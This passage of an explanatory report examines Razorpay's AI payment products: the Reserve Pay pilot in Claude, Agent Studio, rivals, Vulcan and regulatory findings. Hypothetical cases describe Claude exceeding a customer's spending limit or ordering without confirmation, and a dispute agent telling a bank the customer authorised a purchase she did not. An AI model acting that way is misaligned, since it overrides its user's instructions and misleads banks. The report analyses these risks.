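Razorpay lists four supported UPI apps: BHIM, INDmoney, Navi and Paytm. Pine Labs lists PhonePe and Google Pay, the two most widely used UPI apps in India, as "coming soon". Customers can reserve money from savings accounts at eight banks, including State Bank of India, ICICI Bank and Axis Bank, and from some credit cards and credit lines. HDFC Bank, the country's largest private bank, isn't on either company's list.

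It is less clear how many reserves a customer can have at once. Pine Labs says banks currently allow one per person. *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index of NPCI's rules, gives the limit as one per customer for each merchant. A customer in the pilot would have to choose between Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto under the limit Pine Labs describes, but could reserve money with all three under the per-merchant limit, which could tie up as much as ₹30,000.

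### One order, from request to debit

In one of Razorpay's examples, a customer asks Claude for an Italian dinner for two under ₹1,000 from a highly rated restaurant. Suppose she has already reserved ₹3,000 with Swiggy. Claude searches its restaurants, considers what she has liked before and puts a pizza and a pasta dish in the cart. Claude shows her the order and, once she confirms, places it through Razorpay. Swiggy then debits ₹880 from the reserve.

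Razorpay's announcement is inconsistent about whether Claude asks customers to confirm an order. In the Zomato example, Claude orders samosas and tea after "a single confirmation". The Swiggy example mentions no confirmation, and in the Zepto example Claude buys crisps and a Diet Coke as soon as the customer asks. Razorpay may have left out a step. But Reserve Pay doesn't require customers to approve each purchase, so the bank wouldn't stop Claude from ordering without confirmation, and customers have to rely on the pilot's own software to ask for it.

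Razorpay's announcement also doesn't specify whether Swiggy takes the ₹880 when the customer orders or when the food arrives, though the company's documentation describes merchants collecting money as they deliver. If Swiggy takes it at once and the restaurant then cancels, the customer needs a refund. According to Cashfree, a refund doesn't restore the reserve's spending limit, so she would get her ₹880 back but could still spend only the remaining ₹2,120 through the reserve.

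### Can the customer cancel at any time?

Razorpay promises customers "instant consent revocation", but Pine Labs says customers won't find an option to revoke the reserve in their UPI app. They have to ask the merchant to release the money or wait for the block to expire.

NPCI's requirements are closer to Razorpay's promise. NPCI's *Brand Guideline* for Reserve Pay requires the merchant's app to let customers create, change and cancel a reserve. It also shows a customer removing a reserve in her UPI app and receiving confirmation of the removal.

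Pine Labs' answer may be out of date. In its FAQ, one answer lists only ICICI Bank and Axis Bank as supported and another lists eight banks, which suggests that the company added new answers without removing old ones. Pine Labs also gives a single answer on revocation for both Reserve Pay and one-time mandates, and Setu describes one-time mandates as non-revocable. Some UPI apps may also not have added the cancellation screen yet when Pine Labs wrote its answer.

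A customer can probably cancel the reserve, but she may need to do it in the merchant's app. For the dinner order, she would open Swiggy and find Reserve Pay among her payment methods. Razorpay doesn't say whether she can cancel by telling Claude. If she tries that, she should check in one of the apps that the reserve is gone.

"Instant" also needs qualification, because NPCI's guideline sets no deadline for the bank to unblock the money. Cancelling a reserve prevents future debits but doesn't reverse earlier ones. A customer who wants her ₹880 back after dinner has arrived still needs a refund or a successful dispute, although Harshil Mathur, Razorpay's chief executive, called the pilot's transactions "reversible" in the announcement.

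### Has the pilot widened?

Razorpay doesn't appear to have opened the pilot to all Claude users. Das (2026) reported a limited user base in *Razorpay, NPCI launch Agentic Payments on Anthropic’s Claude*, although the headline described the three merchants as going live. Razorpay still refers to "a select group of users" in its explainer about the pilot. The videos in its Reserve Pay documentation show Gemini, ChatGPT and Vodafone, but not Claude. Razorpay has since added payments to other services, including Meta's business agent on WhatsApp, but those launches aren't evidence that more people can pay in Claude.

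NPCI has been working on a more general system, the Unified Agent Protocol. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters report, described a framework that would let agents make small purchases without the customer's approval each time. Apetrei reported that the protocol would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, and that groceries were a likely early use.

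NPCI had planned to launch the protocol in Mumbai on 10 September 2026 but told the industry the evening before that it would wait. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), the protocol needs clearance from the Reserve Bank, and NPCI expected to spend a few more months on concerns such as who is liable when an agent goes wrong. The delay needn't stop the Claude pilot, since Reserve Pay already exists, but it means India still lacks a common way to register shopping agents and check what their users have allowed them to do.

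### Does Agent Studio extend the pilot?

Razorpay presents the ChatGPT pilot, the Claude pilot and Agent Studio as parts of one programme. At the end of its March release, Razorpay says it is "extending this", referring to shopping inside the apps of companies such as Zomato, the cinema chain PVR Inox and the jeweller Bluestone. The phrase doesn't mean that Agent Studio extends the February pilot to merchants.

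The agents themselves have little in common with the pilot:

| | Payment pilot in Claude | Merchant agents in Agent Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the agent serves | The customer | The merchant |
| Whose money moves | The customer's reserved money goes to the merchant | Usually the merchant's, in refunds and disputes; the customer's when she pays through a link or under a mandate |
| Who consents | The customer, with a PIN for the reserve and, in at least one example, a confirmation for the order | The merchant, through permissions and approval gates; customers must also consent to calls, messages and debits |
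| What the agent does | Searches, fills a cart, orders and pays | Contacts customers, times retries, answers disputes and forecasts cash |
| NPCI's role | Named partner and operator of UPI | Operator of UPI, with rules on retries and disputes; not a named partner |
| What can go wrong | A wrong item, an unexpected price or an unwanted order | An unwanted call, a mistaken refund, a false statement to a bank or a missed shortfall |

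None of the four original merchant agents needs Reserve Pay. The cart agent sends an ordinary payment link, and the subscription agent works with mandates. The dispute agent can respond to chargebacks on card payments made outside UPI. A merchant could use all four agents without accepting orders from Claude, and Swiggy wouldn't need any of them to accept such orders.

The merchant agents and the UPI pilot both use Anthropic's models and Razorpay's payment services. Zomato is a merchant in the pilot and also owns Nugget, which powers one version of the cart agent. Customers in the pilot talk to Claude directly, while customers of a merchant using the agents may never know that Claude is involved.

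The word "extends" is therefore accurate for Razorpay's broader business in AI payments, but it is misleading about how the merchant agents work, because they don't give merchants access to the pilot or let an agent spend a customer's reserve.

The two could still affect each other if a merchant used both. Suppose a customer asks Claude to fill a cart just to compare prices, then closes the conversation without ordering. If the merchant's system records an unpaid order, the cart agent might call her the next day.

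Reserve Pay could also distort a cash-flow forecast. If 500 customers each reserve ₹2,000 with a grocer, their banks have blocked ₹1 million, but the grocer hasn't earned any of it yet. Customers can let a block expire without ordering anything, even though Razorpay describes collection from a reserve as "guaranteed". A forecast should therefore include only the part that customers will probably spend, with the usual delay for settlement.

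### A purchase that involves both agents

The two products could overlap with the most at stake in disputes. Neither Razorpay nor the pilot's merchants have described such a case, but a hypothetical example is a grocer that accepts orders through Claude and also uses the Dispute Responder.

Suppose a customer reserves ₹3,000 with the grocer and asks Claude to order a week's rice and cooking oil for no more than ₹800. Claude picks a 10 kg sack of rice instead of a 1 kg bag, and the total comes to ₹1,450. The grocer receives a normal order, delivers it and debits ₹1,450 from the reserve. The bank has no reason to refuse the debit, because it is within the ₹3,000 and goes to the right merchant.

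The customer sees the notification and tells her bank that she never approved the purchase. The bank raises a chargeback, and the grocer's agent starts collecting evidence. It can find the order, the price and the courier's record. The grocer can also retrieve details of the reserve and its debits, which Cashfree's version of Reserve Pay makes available to merchants.

The customer's complaint that Claude exceeded her instructions doesn't fit the usual categories well. The rice arrived and matches its description on the grocer's website, and nobody stole her phone or PIN. A bank could plausibly file the complaint as fraud, as goods not as described, or as no valid claim.

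The result may depend on what happened just before the order. Claude might have shown her the sack and the ₹1,450 total, and she might have confirmed without reading carefully. Or Claude might have ordered without showing her the total. Either way, the grocer would receive the same order and her bank would record the same debit.

| Record | Who has it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the reserve | The customer's bank; the merchant can retrieve the details | She let the grocer take up to ₹3,000 |
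| Debit and notification | The customer's bank and UPI app | The grocer took ₹1,450 and she received notice of it |
| Order and delivery | The grocer and its courier | The grocer received an order for the sack and delivered it |
| Conversation with Claude | The customer, in her Claude account, and probably Anthropic | She set a limit of ₹800, and she did or didn't confirm ₹1,450 |

Only the customer's conversation with Claude can show what she approved, and Razorpay hasn't said that merchants receive any part of it. If the conversation supports her, she can send her bank a screenshot, though the bank may wonder whether she edited it. If it shows that she confirmed the full price, the grocer needs it as evidence, but she has little reason to share it.

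The grocer's agent may also run on a Claude model, but that doesn't give it access to the customer's chat. It shouldn't have access, since the chat could include details about her health, her finances or a cheaper shop she was considering. Agent Studio's audit trail doesn't show what the customer's agent did before the sale, because it records what the grocer's agent did after the complaint.

This gap could cause the dispute agent to make a serious mistake. Seeing that the customer approved a reserve with her PIN, it might write that she "authorised the purchase of ₹1,450". The evidence shows only that she authorised the grocer to debit up to ₹3,000 and that the grocer received and delivered an order for ₹1,450. A merchant that takes orders from shopping agents should require approval for any reply that makes a claim about what the customer agreed to buy.

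Banks have the same difficulty. In a speech the Reserve Bank published on 7 December 2026, its deputy governor Swaminathan J. asked how a bank's monitoring can distinguish a payment the customer authorised from one an agent made with her credentials but against her intentions. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) also reports his view that institutions must be able to determine what an agent may do and give customers ways to restrict or revoke its authority. In the rice order, the reserve let the grocer charge up to ₹3,000, but the customer wanted to spend no more than ₹800 and had told only Claude.

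UPI Circle would solve part of the problem. The bank checks the linked user and device for each payment, so it could establish which software started the payment, but not whether the customer had asked for 1 kg of rice or 10. The planned Unified Agent Protocol is meant to cover an agent's identity, the limits of its authority and who is accountable if it exceeds them. Kanchwala's *India May Soon Let AI Agents Make UPI Payments Without Manual Approval* also mentions audit trails as a possible safeguard. Neither report specifies whether those trails would include the customer's instructions.

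A small record made when the customer confirms the order would solve most of this problem. It could list the merchant, the items, the total price and the time, with a digital signature that shows if anyone changes it later. The customer would keep one copy and the merchant would get another with the order, while the rest of the conversation stayed private. If the record listed a 10 kg sack for ₹1,450, the dispute agent could attach it to its reply. If no such record existed, the grocer would have a good reason to take back the unopened sack and refund the money before the customer went to her bank.

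## Razorpay's position among Indian payment companies

Two of Razorpay's rivals launched AI agents for merchants within six months of Agent Studio's launch. Both already held the payment, refund and dispute records that such agents need, and UPI's rules on mandates, retries and chargebacks are the same for every payment aggregator.

### What rivals offer merchants

| Company | Product | Work it does | Does it act? | Reported users or results |
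|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashfree | Relay, August 2026 | Retries payments, follows up abandoned carts and failed subscriptions, confirms cash-on-delivery orders, files disputes | Yes | A claimed cut in weekly work from 60 hours to 45 minutes |
| PayU | Agent HQ, September 2026 | Follows up transactions, chargebacks, refunds and settlements; helps AI shopping agents find the merchant | Partly; PayU doesn't specify which steps | Three named merchants, no results |
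| Paytm | Connection to Claude, August 2026 | Not clear; its merchant agents were still in development in September | Not clear | None |
| Pine Labs | P3P, June 2026 | Lets AI agents pay selected merchants | Yes, but for shoppers | "Great demand", no figures |

Relay is the closest match to Agent Studio. It can call or text customers and offer them a discount, and Business Standard describes it as contacting people who are "likely to abandon" a purchase. If that wording is exact, Relay may contact customers before they leave, whereas Razorpay's cart agent follows up afterwards. Mayank Juneja, a director of engineering at Cashfree, also suggested using Relay for loan recovery, where it would examine the borrower's mandate and work out when to call again. Razorpay had used nearly the same example in March.

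Cashfree's claim of 45 minutes a week is hard to believe for a shop that supervises its agent. It leaves about six minutes a day to read draft dispute replies, approve refunds and check what the agent told customers. A shop could get down to 45 minutes by approving almost everything in advance, but it would then learn about mistakes from its customers.

Cashfree's Relay was free at launch, but the company plans to charge by results later, using measures such as carts converted and disputes resolved. Its merchants, like Razorpay's, will then have to ask which sales would have happened anyway. Cashfree said it runs Relay on its own infrastructure and sends no merchant transaction data to outside AI providers. Razorpay's terms allow it to send merchant data to model providers abroad, so Cashfree has a clear selling point with cautious merchants if it puts the promise in the contract.

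PayU, whose backers include the investment group Prosus, calls Agent HQ an "AI agent store". According to the company's press release, *Meet PayU Agent HQ* (Business Standard, 2026), merchants pick an agent from their dashboard, choose how often it runs and receive its output by email and WhatsApp. This would suit a daily list of open chargebacks. It is less clear how much of the work the agents complete on their own. For example, an agent that handles "refund escalations" might pay the refund or only pass the case to PayU's support team.

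About half of Agent HQ is for selling. It makes a merchant's products available to shoppers who use Claude, ChatGPT or WhatsApp, and lets merchants build their own shopping assistants. PayU cites industry reports that shoppers referred by AI convert up to three times better, but these aren't results from Agent HQ. PayU names Policybazaar, Daily Objects and Pinq Polka as users, which is more than Razorpay has done for Agent Studio. It doesn't disclose which agents the three use or what they gained.

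Paytm is harder to compare because a connection to Claude might only let a merchant ask about yesterday's sales, or it might also include tools that send payment links and refunds. Either way, a chat connection normally acts only when the merchant asks, while an agent like Relay can start work when a payment fails. Business Standard's *Agentic AI becomes table stakes for Indian fintechs chasing higher margins* (2026) reported in September that Paytm was still working on agents for merchants, whereas Cashfree, Razorpay and the payment-software company Juspay had already released theirs.

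Pine Labs competes mainly with Razorpay's payment pilots in Claude and ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Amrish Rau, told analysts that AI writes 90% of new code in at least four of its divisions, but that refers to its own engineers' work. PhonePe isn't among the five companies listed in Business Standard's survey summary. This is weak evidence that PhonePe has no merchant agents, though a major launch before September would probably have put it on the list.

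Cashfree has since moved into shopping agents too. Its Checkout for Agents adapts the payment page for software that has trouble filling in forms designed for people, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI agents go shopping, Cashfree wants to link intent and payments* (2026), so by November Cashfree was competing with Razorpay for both the buyer's and the seller's side of a sale.

### Was Agent Studio a world first?

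Harshil Mathur called the product "the world's first Agent Studio for payments" at the March launch, according to NewKerala's *Razorpay Launches World's First AI Agent Studio to Automate Payments*. In an interview in *Razorpay Launches AI Agent Studio to Automate Business Operations*, he described it as "an agent platform that is built on top of payments".

Most of the parts of Agent Studio already existed. In November 2024, Stripe released a toolkit that lets developers give an AI agent payment functions, such as creating a payment link. Stripe already offered AI-timed payment retries when it introduced Smart Disputes, its AI dispute service, in 2025. A merchant could automate two of the four original Agent Studio jobs with Stripe before March 2026, at least in countries where Stripe offers those services. But Stripe sold them as separate features, and a merchant needed a developer to build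 anything new with the toolkit.

Chargebee, which sells subscription billing software, offers ready-made agents under that name. One answers questions about the product, another looks up customers and invoices, and a third, which works only in test accounts, sets up a catalogue of plans and prices. Chargebee lists custom-built agents and human approval of changes as upcoming features. Its documentation is undated, so it doesn't show which company was first. Even if Chargebee was first, its agents mostly find information and prepare settings, and none responds to a bank or calls a customer.

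Razorpay's claim is therefore defensible only for the combination of ready-made agents that act on a merchant's payments, a marketplace open to other companies' agents, and a no-code builder, all from the company that processes the payments. None of the Stripe or Chargebee products has all three. Razorpay didn't fully have them in March either, because the builder was in beta and outside developers could not yet publish freely. Among these companies, Razorpay was the first to announce the combination, but the individual jobs its agents do were not new.

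### Vulcan, a model that reads payments

In August 2026 Razorpay launched Vulcan, its own foundation model, which is a large AI model trained once and used for many tasks. Razorpay built it with NVIDIA chips and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and called it India's first foundation model for payments. Outside India, Stripe had announced one in May 2025.

Vulcan and Claude both use the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Claude can read a customer's complaint and write a reply, while Vulcan takes in roughly 3,000 signals about a transaction and scores the possible outcomes. In the example in Razorpay's release, published by Amazon (2026), a shopper's ₹2,400 payment for running shoes fails although her card, bank and balance are all fine. The system had chosen one of several possible routes through banks and gateways, and that route was briefly unreliable. Vulcan scores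 every route before the attempt and picks the one most likely to work.

A general language model is poorly suited to that routing decision. It would have to receive thousands of signals as text and answer while the shopper waits, and it hasn't been trained on Razorpay's record of which routes failed. But Vulcan can't phone Meera to ask what went wrong.

Razorpay also uses the model to detect fraud across merchants, flag risky cash-on-delivery orders and choose which payment method to show first. Separate models usually do these jobs, but the company argues that a shared model can, for example, use what it learns from fraud to improve routing.

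Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Razorpay trained Vulcan on about 3 trillion data points from 4 billion payments, which is about 750 per payment, not 3,000. Many signals may be blank for a given payment, or the company may count them differently. The release also uses "3 trillion data points" for the live tests before launch, so the figure could describe the training data, the test data or both.

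### What a gain of 8–10% means

Razorpay reports an "8-10% improvement in payment success rates" from early parts of the model. It doesn't give a starting rate or say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points.

| Success rate before | After a relative gain of 8–10% | After a gain of 8–10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.6–77% | 78–80% |
| 90% | 97.2–99% | 98–100% |

The second row is hard to accept for payments in general. Even its lowest figure, 97.2%, would mean that Vulcan had removed 72% of all failures. Payments often fail because the customer has too little money or enters the wrong PIN, and better routing can't fix either problem. The gain is more plausible for a group of payments that often failed before, or for merchants whose earlier routing was poor.

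Razorpay also doesn't describe what it compared Vulcan with. If it compared August with January, an improvement at one large bank could account for part of the gain.

A higher success rate per attempt also doesn't always mean higher sales. If Meera's first payment fails but she taps "Pay" again and it works, the success rate is 50% and the shop sells one pair of shoes. With Vulcan she would pay at the first attempt, so the rate would be 100%, but the shop would still sell one pair. The share of shoppers who end up paying is a more useful comparison for merchants.

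The fraud figures have the same weakness. Detecting eight times as much international card fraud would be impressive if the old system caught a tenth of it, but much less so if it caught one case in a thousand. Razorpay also doesn't disclose how many honest foreign customers the model blocked. Its claim to find five times as many fraudulent or disputed transactions "without increasing the number of alerts" is more useful, because it rules out the possibility that the model found more simply by flagging more payments.

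The release names Blinkit, the savings app Bachatt and redBus as customers that have benefited, but it doesn't mention Agent Studio. Vulcan could plausibly help the agents, for example by giving the subscription agent the best hour to retry a payment, but Razorpay hasn't announced such a link. The claimed 8–10% applies to routing and related decisions on live payments and isn't a recovery rate for the merchant agents.

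### Selling inside WhatsApp and merchants' own apps

On 17 November 2026, Razorpay added its payments to Meta Business Agent, an AI assistant that answers a merchant's customers on WhatsApp. The assistant uses information from the merchant to recommend products and answer questions in the customer's language. When a customer wants to buy, it creates a Razorpay link for paying by card, online banking or UPI. The merchant sets the assistant's hours and can take over a conversation at any time.

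Radar Digital's *Razorpay integrates payments into Meta's AI on WhatsApp* reports that the feature is open to eligible small businesses in India that already use Razorpay and sell on Meta's platforms. Many small shops take orders by chat and then send payment details by hand, so the integration saves them a step. But Meta supplies the assistant and owns the platform where the sale happens. Razorpay collects the payment, which another aggregator could also do if Meta allowed it.

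Meta's assistant also overlaps with Agent Studio. It could be answering a shop's customer on WhatsApp while Razorpay's cart agent contacts her about the same unpaid order, perhaps with a different discount. Merchants who use both can avoid conflicting discounts by deciding which one may make offers.

Razorpay's other shopping product, which it calls "agentic commerce", works inside merchants' existing apps. Mathur told ANI, in an interview carried by The Tribune, that a customer could open the Zomato app, ask for samosas from one place and tea from another, and have the app buy them. Merchants have an advantage here over selling through ChatGPT or Claude, because the customer stays in their app and sees only their offers. The customer benefits less, because someone who has already opened Zomato can order samosas in a few taps. Chat would help more with a vague request, such as dinner for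 six with two vegetarians. Razorpay hasn't published how many people order this way.

### Size, finances and the planned listing

Razorpay has filed for an initial public offering but is not yet listed. According to Business Standard's *Razorpay IPO to include ₹2,700 crore fresh issue, large investor OFS* (2026), the company proposes to issue up to ₹2,700 crore (27 billion rupees) in new shares, as set out in updated draft papers dated 2 December 2026. Existing shareholders, including Tiger Global, Ribbit Capital and both founders, plan to sell up to 306 million existing shares and will keep the proceeds.

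Razorpay is targeting an IPO valuation of around $5 billion, according to Rediff's *What Razorpay's Sebi IPO Approval Means For Fintech Market* (2026), which also reports that PhonePe's offering is on hold. Free Press Journal's *Razorpay Plans To Launch $600 Million IPO By February* reports that Razorpay aims to launch the IPO by February 2027.

| | April–September 2025 | April–September 2026 | Change |
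|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from operations | ₹2,192.9 crore | ₹2,408 crore | +9.8% |
| Total expenses | ₹2,464.7 crore | ₹2,578.7 crore | +4.6% |
| Net loss | ₹224.8 crore | ₹169.9 crore | −24.4% |

Razorpay still loses about ₹7 for every ₹100 of revenue. Its loss for the full year to March 2026 was ₹391.9 crore, down from ₹1,225.3 crore the year before. Revenue grew by less than 10%, which is modest for a company that wants investors to see it as an AI business. This helps explain why Razorpay wants to sell merchants something besides payment processing, where margins are thin.

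The company plans to spend ₹440 crore of the new money on subscriptions to AI tools and other technology products, and ₹530 crore on cloud infrastructure, over the financial years 2028 to 2030. If spread evenly, the ₹440 crore comes to about ₹147 crore a year, or 3% of revenue at the current rate. Because it covers more than AI models, it can't be used to work out what Razorpay pays Anthropic or what one run of an agent costs.

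### The regulator's findings

The same papers disclose two breaches that matter to a merchant deciding whether to let Razorpay's software act on its account. Prokerala's *Razorpay suffered Rs 58 crore breach-related losses, faced RBI scrutiny* (2026) reports that someone gained unauthorised access at Razorpay's Malaysian subsidiary in October 2026 and diverted about ₹50.9 crore from a merchant account. In May 2022, attackers altered messages from customers' browsers so that failed payments appeared as approved. The company lost ₹7.44 crore and recovered ₹1.24 crore of it.

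Neither incident involved Agent Studio, as far as the report shows. But an agent would act on false payment records like those from the 2022 attack. A cart agent that read "approved" would stop contacting a customer who had never paid, and a dispute agent might send the false record to a bank as proof.

The Reserve Bank of India inspected Razorpay Payments, the group's licensed company, in May 2026. It found that the company had approved policies allowing staff to waive some mandatory identity checks on merchants, including verification of the PAN tax number, and that some merchants' documents were missing. Razorpay had launched its Agentic Experience Platform two months earlier, promising 5-minute sign-up. The findings give the regulator a reason to look closely at any faster sign-up process, though they don't show that the new system skips checks, and software may apply them more consistently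 than staff do.

The Reserve Bank also assessed the company's net worth at ₹190 crore, compared with ₹736.53 crore in the company's audited certificate. The figures differ because the two calculations treated certain preference shares and tax assets differently. The lower figure is still far above the ₹15 crore a payment aggregator needs when it applies, but the regulator considered the discrepancy a violation.

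### Which advantages would last?

Razorpay's licences protect it more from new startups than from established rivals. A startup could build a good dispute agent in a few months, but it couldn't collect payments for merchants without authorisation. Cashfree and PayU already process payments and are regulated by the same central bank.

Razorpay's access to merchants is also not exclusive. PayU has more than 450,000 merchants and can put agents in their dashboards too, and many businesses use more than one payment company. If a shop takes 70% of its payments through Razorpay and 30% through Cashfree, each company's agent starts with only that company's share of the records, so the shop has a reason to prefer Razorpay's agent, which starts with more of them. The agents may therefore strengthen whichever company already handles most of a merchant's payments. An independent company that connected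 to both could see all the shop's payments, but it would need each company's cooperation to act on them.

Payment data is more likely to give Razorpay a lasting advantage. The company can see which evidence won disputes at a particular bank and on which day of the month subscribers' debits succeed. If it uses this history to improve the agents, a rival with fewer cases would struggle to match them, even with the same language model. But PayU makes the same argument about its own transaction history, and Razorpay has shown only that it trained Vulcan on such data, not that the merchant agents learn from it.

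The agents' list of jobs gives Razorpay little protection from rivals, as Relay showed after less than six months. Other developers can also use the Claude Agent SDK, and the speech companies Razorpay works with can sell to its rivals. Better models will improve all these products at about the same time.

Razorpay's costs also depend on outside suppliers. If Anthropic or ElevenLabs raised its prices, Razorpay would have to accept a smaller margin, charge merchants more, or switch suppliers and retest its agents. Falling model prices would help Razorpay, but also Cashfree and PayU. Vulcan reduces Razorpay's dependence on suppliers for routing and fraud, but it can't replace a language model in a phone call.

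UPI's common rules limit what any company can charge extra for. Razorpay's subscription agent can't retry a failed payment a fourth time, and NPCI's planned protocol for shopping agents would give rivals access to the same payment system. Razorpay can still compete on the quality of its agents' work, but to do so it needs to show merchants results.

### What is known about Agent Studio's use

There is almost no public evidence of how much merchants use Agent Studio. Razorpay hasn't published the number of merchants enrolled or agent runs, the amount of money recovered, or a case study of a named merchant. The customers in its other announcements aren't evidence of Agent Studio use either. Blinkit, Bachatt and redBus use parts of Vulcan, and the 35,000 voice calls that ElevenLabs described went to Razorpay's own merchants.

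In November 2026, Razorpay won an Economic Times award for the most innovative AI product for a chief operating officer's office. According to Business Standard's *Razorpay Wins 'Most Innovative AI Product for COO's Office'* (2026), the award recognised how Razorpay uses AI in its own operations. The award is therefore not evidence that merchants have adopted the agents.

In September, two months after Razorpay's standard terms took effect, the Business Standard survey found that most Indian payment companies' agents were still in testing and that income from them was at an early stage. The half-year accounts don't show Razorpay's income from agents either, since they don't split revenue by product and Razorpay may waive fees for early users.

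The agents have drawn no prominent public complaints, but that is weak evidence that they work well. A customer who gets an unwanted call from one would complain to the shop or her telecom operator, and may not know Razorpay was involved. A merchant whose agent loses a dispute may blame the bank.

Few merchants may have been using the agents by August 2026, or Razorpay may not yet have measured what they added. These explanations are likelier than Razorpay holding back good results, though a few months of trials may be too little to publish. Companies preparing to sell shares have to be careful about what they announce, but confidentially filing its first IPO papers in June didn't keep Razorpay from publishing percentage gains for Vulcan in August.
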